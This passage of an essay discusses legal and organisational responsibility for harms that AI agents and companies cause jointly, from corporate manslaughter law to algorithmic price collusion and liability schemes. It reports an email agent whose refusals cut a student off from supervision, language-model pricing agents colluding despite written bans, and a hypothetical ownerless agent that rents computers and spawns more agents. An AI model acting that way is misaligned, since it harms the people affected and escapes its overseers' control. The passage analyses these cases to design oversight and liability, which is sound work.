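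In one example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. The agent declines meetings that seem unimportant, and over time its refusals cut a student off from supervision. Having her approve each message would defeat the purpose of using the agent, and each refusal may have looked reasonable on its own. The fault was probably in the agent's instructions, which should have distinguished students' requests from routine ones. Many joint harms build up in this way, and an overseer who looks only at individual acts will miss them.

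Baum and colleagues would make the head of the group answer to the student even if the head could not have foreseen the harm, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. But she would be open to blame only if she could neither justify the refusals nor give a good excuse. This distinction would make the role fairer, though newspapers would probably not respect it after a plane crash.

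They also hold that an overseer has a duty to postpone using a system that nobody can properly oversee. They call oversight that is only for show "oversight theatre". An overseer who cannot postpone anything will often have little else to offer. By this standard, the safety lead in the AI experiments had a real job because it could change any file, while the National Intelligence Director's job was partly theatre.

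Baum and colleagues are closer to Mohsen and Naumov than to Naumov and Tao on the number of responsible parties. The developer has to supply a system that people can oversee, and the organisation using it has to appoint a competent overseer. They regard this abundance of responsibility as manageable. That seems right when the duties differ, since a developer that supplied an uncontrollable system cannot excuse itself by blaming the overseer.

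### When nobody can make the appointment

All these proposals work only if someone has the authority to appoint an overseer. The company with six factories can divide control among its agents as it likes. But if three factories have three owners, closing the gap requires one owner to hand control of a factory to another, and they may all be unwilling.

AI agents with different owners raise the same problem. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms where an agent may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others. There might then be no single person whose choices explain what the agent did.

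Each owner could appoint an overseer for its own agents, but that overseer would see only part of the problem. Suppose 20 companies each run 50 of the instances that overloaded the flood-warning server. Each company's overseer would see 2,500 requests a minute, about 6% of what the server can handle, and would have no reason to worry.

The server's operator is much better placed because it can see the total and refuse the excess without anyone else's permission. An overseer does not have to control all the agents if it controls something the harm requires. If two unconnected developers ran the instances that exposed patients' diagnoses, neither could oversee both instances. But the hospital could still require a named person to approve every release of its records. That person would have to judge each release as if a list of residents were already public.

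Some joint harms have no such bottleneck. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests creating legal structures for collectives of agents, modelled on company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity. Investigators would also need records to trace which agents contributed. But someone would still have to decide which agents belonged to a collective and make their owners join. Sellers whose pricing agents are keeping prices high have no reason to volunteer, so a legislature would probably have to compel them, as it can impose duties on AI companies.

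## How the law treats wrongs that no one person committed

Courts dealt with joint harms long before anyone built AI agents, mostly in cases against companies. For most of the twentieth century, English law made it almost impossible to convict a large company of killing anyone, because prosecutors had to prove that one senior person had committed the whole crime.

### Why the ferry prosecution failed

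After the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, an inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases. In June 1989 prosecutors charged seven individuals and the ferry company, by then called P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in October 1990, when Mr Justice Turner told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, including the captain. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

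Turner had already ruled that a company can commit manslaughter, which English lawyers had long doubted. But the crime required a guilty state of mind, and a company has no mind. English courts dealt with this through the *identification doctrine*, under which a company is guilty only if someone senior enough to embody it is guilty. Very few people are that senior. In an earlier case, the House of Lords had decided that the manager of a Tesco supermarket was not, because Tesco had hundreds of shop managers and could not be identified with each of them.

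In its 1996 report *Legislating the Criminal Code*, the Law Commission, which reviews English law, gives two reasons for the acquittals. The first is Turner's ruling that English law did not allow the faults of different people to be added together. Suppose one manager ignored the suggestion of warning lights, another cut the number of officers, and a third never wrote clear orders. Each fault might be ordinary carelessness, but all three together might be bad enough for manslaughter. Under this ruling, the company could be guilty only if one of its senior people was.

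The second reason was a lack of evidence that the risk was obvious, which would have been a problem however many people were involved. Under the test then in force, prosecutors had to show that each defendant had ignored an obvious and serious risk. Masters who had worked for the company said it had never occurred to them that a ship might sail with its doors open. Witnesses from other shipping lines described their own precautions but did not call the company's system obviously dangerous. Turner would not let the jury infer that the risk was obvious merely because the system had failed.

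The Law Commission thought this evidence would have caused difficulty even if Turner had allowed the faults to be added together. So the identification doctrine was only part of the problem. When a whole industry has got used to a danger, as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings, it is hard to prove that one firm's failure to notice it was exceptional.

The doctrine also made small companies much easier to convict than large ones. By 1996 prosecutors in England had charged only four companies with manslaughter and convicted one. It was a one-man business, so its managing director's guilt automatically made the company guilty. The Herald Families Association complained that a board could build an "impenetrable defence" by making none of its members responsible for safety. Thompson's proposal to name an overseer would have been legally risky for the ferry company, because the overseer's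 guilt might have made the company guilty too.

### The 2007 Act

Parliament replaced this rule for deaths with the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, which came into force in April 2008. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what anyone could reasonably expect of the organisation. The official notes to the Act explain that liability no longer depends on the guilt of any individual.

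Prosecutors may now add up several people's failings, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Corporate Manslaughter*. Senior managers must have contributed substantially to the breach, but their own part need not be gross. "Senior" now includes people who play a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation, not only those who control it. Prosecutors also don't have to prove that the risk of death was obvious, and the jury may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the company encouraged the failure.

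The three managers' faults would therefore count together if a similar case came to court today. A conviction would still be uncertain, because the defence could use the evidence from other shipping lines to argue that the company's conduct was not far below the normal standard. But the jury would be judging how the company ran its ships, which is what the inquiry criticised.

The penalty is a fine, with a sentencing guideline range of £180,000 to £20 million. The court can also order the company to fix what went wrong and to publicise its conviction. No individual can be guilty of this offence, even as an accomplice. Prosecutors who want to punish a manager have to prove that manager's own gross negligence, so the company's conviction does not establish whether any individual was to blame. Pettit and List defend a similar position on group agents.

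However, prosecutors can add failings together only within a single organisation. When several companies work on one project, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider separately whether each owed the victim a duty and committed a gross breach. Suppose five firms refurbish a building, and each is somewhat careless because it trusts the next to check its work. The project might fall far below any reasonable standard, but if no firm does so by itself, none has committed corporate manslaughter. If one company had employed everyone involved, prosecutors could have counted all their failings together.

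The Grenfell Tower fire may show how much this matters. Police have asked prosecutors to consider corporate manslaughter among other charges, Reuters reports. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) includes a government department and the local council among the 20 companies and organisations in the police files. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect the cases to be difficult because of the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility. But the inquiry found much worse than mild carelessness at some of the firms, so those firms may not escape liability just because the fault was spread across several of them.

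For other crimes, English law now counts the guilt of more people as the company's. Since 29 June 2026, a company can be guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, as Skadden's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. A 2023 statute had already introduced a similar rule for economic crimes.

Someone senior must still commit the whole offence. Sarch (2024) argues in *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine* that a manager can get around the 2023 statute by keeping information from people, so that nobody in the company ever knows enough to be guilty. The 2026 reform extends the same approach to more crimes and seems to leave this loophole open.

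### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes let prosecutors add together what a company's different employees knew. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a First Circuit appeal about withdrawals by a customer, James McDonough. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena.

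The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

On appeal, the bank argued that this instruction allowed a jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The judges replied that large companies deliberately divide knowledge among their staff, so they cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had combined it. Lawyers call this the *collective knowledge* doctrine.

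The case was a less pure example than the instruction suggests. A former teller testified that one head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, think the conviction rested on that head teller's intent. But the appeal judges also said that the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable.

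Nyquist and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, give a cleaner example. One employee certifies to the government that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another employee knows of a conflict but doesn't know about the certificate. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knew that it had made the statement and knew the facts that made it false. But the crime also requires someone to have lied on purpose, and neither employee did. Courts have generally refused to combine two innocent people's knowledge into an intention to lie.

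Even a court that seemed to accept such a theory later declined to apply it. In 2015 a judge in California refused to dismiss charges against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, although the prosecutor had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees together. At trial, the judge told the jury that to convict, it had to find that one particular employee had wilfully broken the law.

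The Justice Department has since shifted its focus further towards individuals. In December 2025, two senior officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge someone whose conduct counts as the company's. England abandoned much the same requirement in 2007 for prosecuting companies over deaths.

NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes critics who have complained since the 1990s that the collective knowledge doctrine turns negligence into a more serious crime. In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Connor Elliott imagines a tax firm employee who unknowingly submits a false return while the colleague who knows the truth is off sick. On the broadest reading of the doctrine, the firm has knowingly submitted a false return.

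The danger grows with the size of the company. If each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knowing some fact, a firm of 20 people has about a 2% chance of "knowing" it, but a firm of 10,000 is almost certain to. The identification doctrine has the opposite bias. It lets large companies escape liability because no senior person knows enough.

Some scholars would therefore apply the doctrine only to companies that avoid finding out what they are doing. Elliott thinks this is confused, because the company would have to know something and avoid knowing it at the same time. He would instead ask whether the company had systems that could gather the information the law requires and act on it. On this test, the tax firm is innocent if it had a working procedure for reporting false figures and somebody failed to follow it. This seems the best of the three approaches, because it judges the organisation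 by something its managers can change.

The test also suits the two AI instances that exposed patients' diagnoses. If one company ran both, it would count as knowing about both files under the collective knowledge doctrine. Under Elliott's test, the question would be whether the company had any procedure for comparing what its instances published. If separate companies ran them, there would be nothing to combine under either approach.

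### High prices without an agreement

Competition law's ban on price fixing is one of the clearest examples of a rule that everyone can obey while the harm it is meant to prevent still occurs. Competitors may not agree on prices, but each may watch what the others charge and respond. If two sellers' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high by reacting to each other, customers pay as much as they would to a cartel, even though the sellers never agreed on prices.

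*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that pricing algorithms could learn to collude in a simulated market. In the main experiment, two sellers each used a simple algorithm that learned by trial and error. In every round, each algorithm saw the previous prices and chose one of 15 prices. The algorithms could not send messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. The sellers still ended up with about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. This fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

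The researchers then forced one algorithm to undercut the other. The second algorithm cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. Human cartels deter cheating in the same way, by making a price cut unprofitable.

The algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to learn this, or more than 2,300 years for shops that changed prices once a day. It was therefore reasonable to doubt that such learning would matter in practice, unless sellers first trained their algorithms in a simulation.

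Language models weaken this objection because their training already covers a good deal about markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. The copies kept prices above the competitive level. When the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, the copies charged less, but still more than the competitive price. A shopkeeper could easily use either set of instructions without suspecting that the wording would affect what customers paid.

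Telling the agents not to collude may not help. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested several language models in a simulated market where sellers choose how much to produce, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in half the runs when there were no rules against it. A written ban in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement, but a system that watched the market and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion to 5.6% of runs. Monitoring and penalties are the remedy whether the agents failed to recognise what they were doing as collusion or recognised it and colluded anyway because the profit outweighed the ban.

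These experiments show that requiring proof of an agreement may be the wrong legal test. They all used small, simplified markets, so they don't establish how often algorithms raise prices in real ones.

Cases about shared software are easier, because the sellers have at least all dealt with the same company. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential rent data, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. Each landlord could say it had only bought software and followed sensible advice.

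In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement bars RealPage from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and lets it train its models on such data only when the data are at least a year old. RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms resemble the bans that Shi and Naumov study, because they forbid one identifiable act that the harmful combination requires and still let landlords use the software.

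Competing businesses do not break the law merely by using the same software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program. The guests who sued did not claim that the program passed confidential data between the hotels, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any method, in any industry, that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing someone to adopt the price the method recommends. It also makes starting a case easier, because claimants no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers.

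Two shops that separately ask the same language model what to charge might be using a shared tool under this definition. But if neither has agreed to anything or coerced anyone, they have not broken AB 325, even if the model's answers keep both their prices high. A legislature could forbid high prices themselves, but then a shop would need to know the competitive price to comply. A legislature could more easily regulate how sellers test their algorithms, for example by requiring a large seller to check in a simulation whether its algorithm punishes rivals for cutting prices.

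### One agent, several companies

Pricing cases usually involve similar companies making the same kind of decision, whereas an AI agent often depends on several companies that do different things. Suppose a bakery uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A start-up built the agent on another developer's model, and a third company supplies the tool that reads invoices. The tool removes currency symbols to tidy the text. When an invoice arrives for 40,000 yen, about £200, the agent pays £40,000, and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money.

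Everyone has a fairly good defence. The toolmaker mentioned in its manual that the tool removed symbols. The developer had warned that its model sometimes guesses when information is missing. The start-up recommended human approval for payments above £50,000, and the bakery followed that advice.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties among providers of models, providers of systems built on those models, and deployers of those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this division suits ordinary software better than agents. It assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company's role is distinct. All three assumptions are doubtful for an agent, because it can take up new tools and adapt its behaviour.

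The companies also know different things. The developer may not know which tools its model will use, the start-up cannot fully inspect the model, and the bakery knows little about either. The Act relies heavily on providers to tell others what they need to know, which Gardhouse and colleagues think is not enough when responsibility is so fragmented. In the bakery's case, for example, the toolmaker and the developer both disclosed the relevant weakness, but nobody had the job of considering the two warnings together.

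Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as some used in education or the courts. An agent that pays a bakery's bills would probably not be high-risk. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Enforcement is split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay action against an agent that concerns both.

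Fixed roles still have the advantage that a company can find out its duties before anything goes wrong. The obvious fix is to keep the roles and add a duty to test the parts together. In the bakery's case, that duty would fall on the start-up because it chose both the model and the tool. The duty would help less if the agent found a new tool by itself after the start-up had finished testing.

How far such a duty can reach depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern every agent, several may share a platform under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can fix most problems itself in the first situation, but needs the cooperation of others in the second. On the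 open internet, some failures are beyond any single organisation's controls.

### Making someone pay

When nobody can prove fault, a legislature can impose *strict liability*, which makes a person or company liable for a harm without proof that they were careless. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes this for some crimes involving AI agents that hire people through online platforms. Such an agent might pay one person to photograph a building, another to rent a van and a third to collect a parcel. None of them needs to know that they are helping with a burglary, and the AI cannot have criminal intent in law.

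Krook would make users and the people they hire strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would punish anyone who knowingly bypasses an AI's safeguards. He would make developers strictly liable for harm to the public and for risks to whole systems. He rejects punishing the AI itself as impractical. Rossini (2026) also finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

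The best argument for strict liability is that it removes the incentive to stay ignorant. The ferry company's board was legally safer when no director was responsible for safety, and an AI company that doesn't have to prove it took care may likewise prefer not to investigate what its agents do together. A company that must pay for the harm regardless has good reason to investigate. It can also spread the cost through its prices or buy insurance, whereas a victim may lose everything in one accident.

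But a company can be strictly liable for a harm it had no realistic way to foresee, and fear of this might keep small firms from offering useful products. The objection is stronger when strict liability can lead to a criminal conviction. Someone who collected a parcel for an AI agent may have done only what a careful courier would do, and convicting that person seems unjust even if it would deter others. Strict liability is much easier to defend for compensation than for punishment, and easier to defend for developers than for people hired by the hour.

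Strict liability also leaves open which of several companies should pay. Suppose four companies contribute to an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a £1 million loss, an average of £10,000 a year. Any one of them could prevent the loss with a check costing £4,000. If one company must pay for the whole loss, it will buy the check. If each must pay a quarter, the check would save each company only £2,500 a year on average. None of them will buy it, so splitting the liability is enough to diffuse responsibility.

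The four could solve the problem by contributing £1,000 each, as long as they know about one another and can agree. That is usually possible for companies that build a product together, but usually not for companies whose agents met by chance on the internet.

Many legal systems let a victim recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, which then has to claim the others' shares from them. This rule, *joint and several liability*, spares victims from working out who did what and protects them if one company is bankrupt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets victims claim this way when several companies are liable for the same damage. The directive would not help the bakery, because only individuals can claim under it, and not for purely financial losses. Joint and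 several liability is hard on a rich company that played a minor part, since victims will naturally sue whoever can pay.

Under either kind of liability, a claimant must still show that a company caused the harm. When 20 companies' agents together overload a flood-warning server, each company can truthfully say that the server would have failed even without its own 2,500 requests. A court could instead divide the loss by each company's share of the traffic, so that a £1 million loss would cost each of them £50,000. The California Supreme Court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it. The court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. To do this for AI agents, a court would need reliable records of whose agents sent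 the requests.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their scheme, which they base on medieval English law about animals. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a pet dog, whose owner pays for any damage. A dangerous system with an owner is like a fierce dog, which needs closer regulation. Low-risk systems without an owner are like foxes, which people mostly tolerated, and dangerous ones without an owner are like wolves, which people hunted down.

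Farrar's example of a wolf is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but the agents in that case came from OpenAI, which a court could order to pay damages. A better example would be an agent that earns its own money, rents computers and starts more agents after its original owner has disappeared. Liability rules would not deter it or compensate its victims, because there would be nobody to sue. Lawmakers would have to act before the harm occurred, for instance by forbidding banks and computing companies to serve an agent unless an identifiable person or company had agreed to accept responsibility for it.
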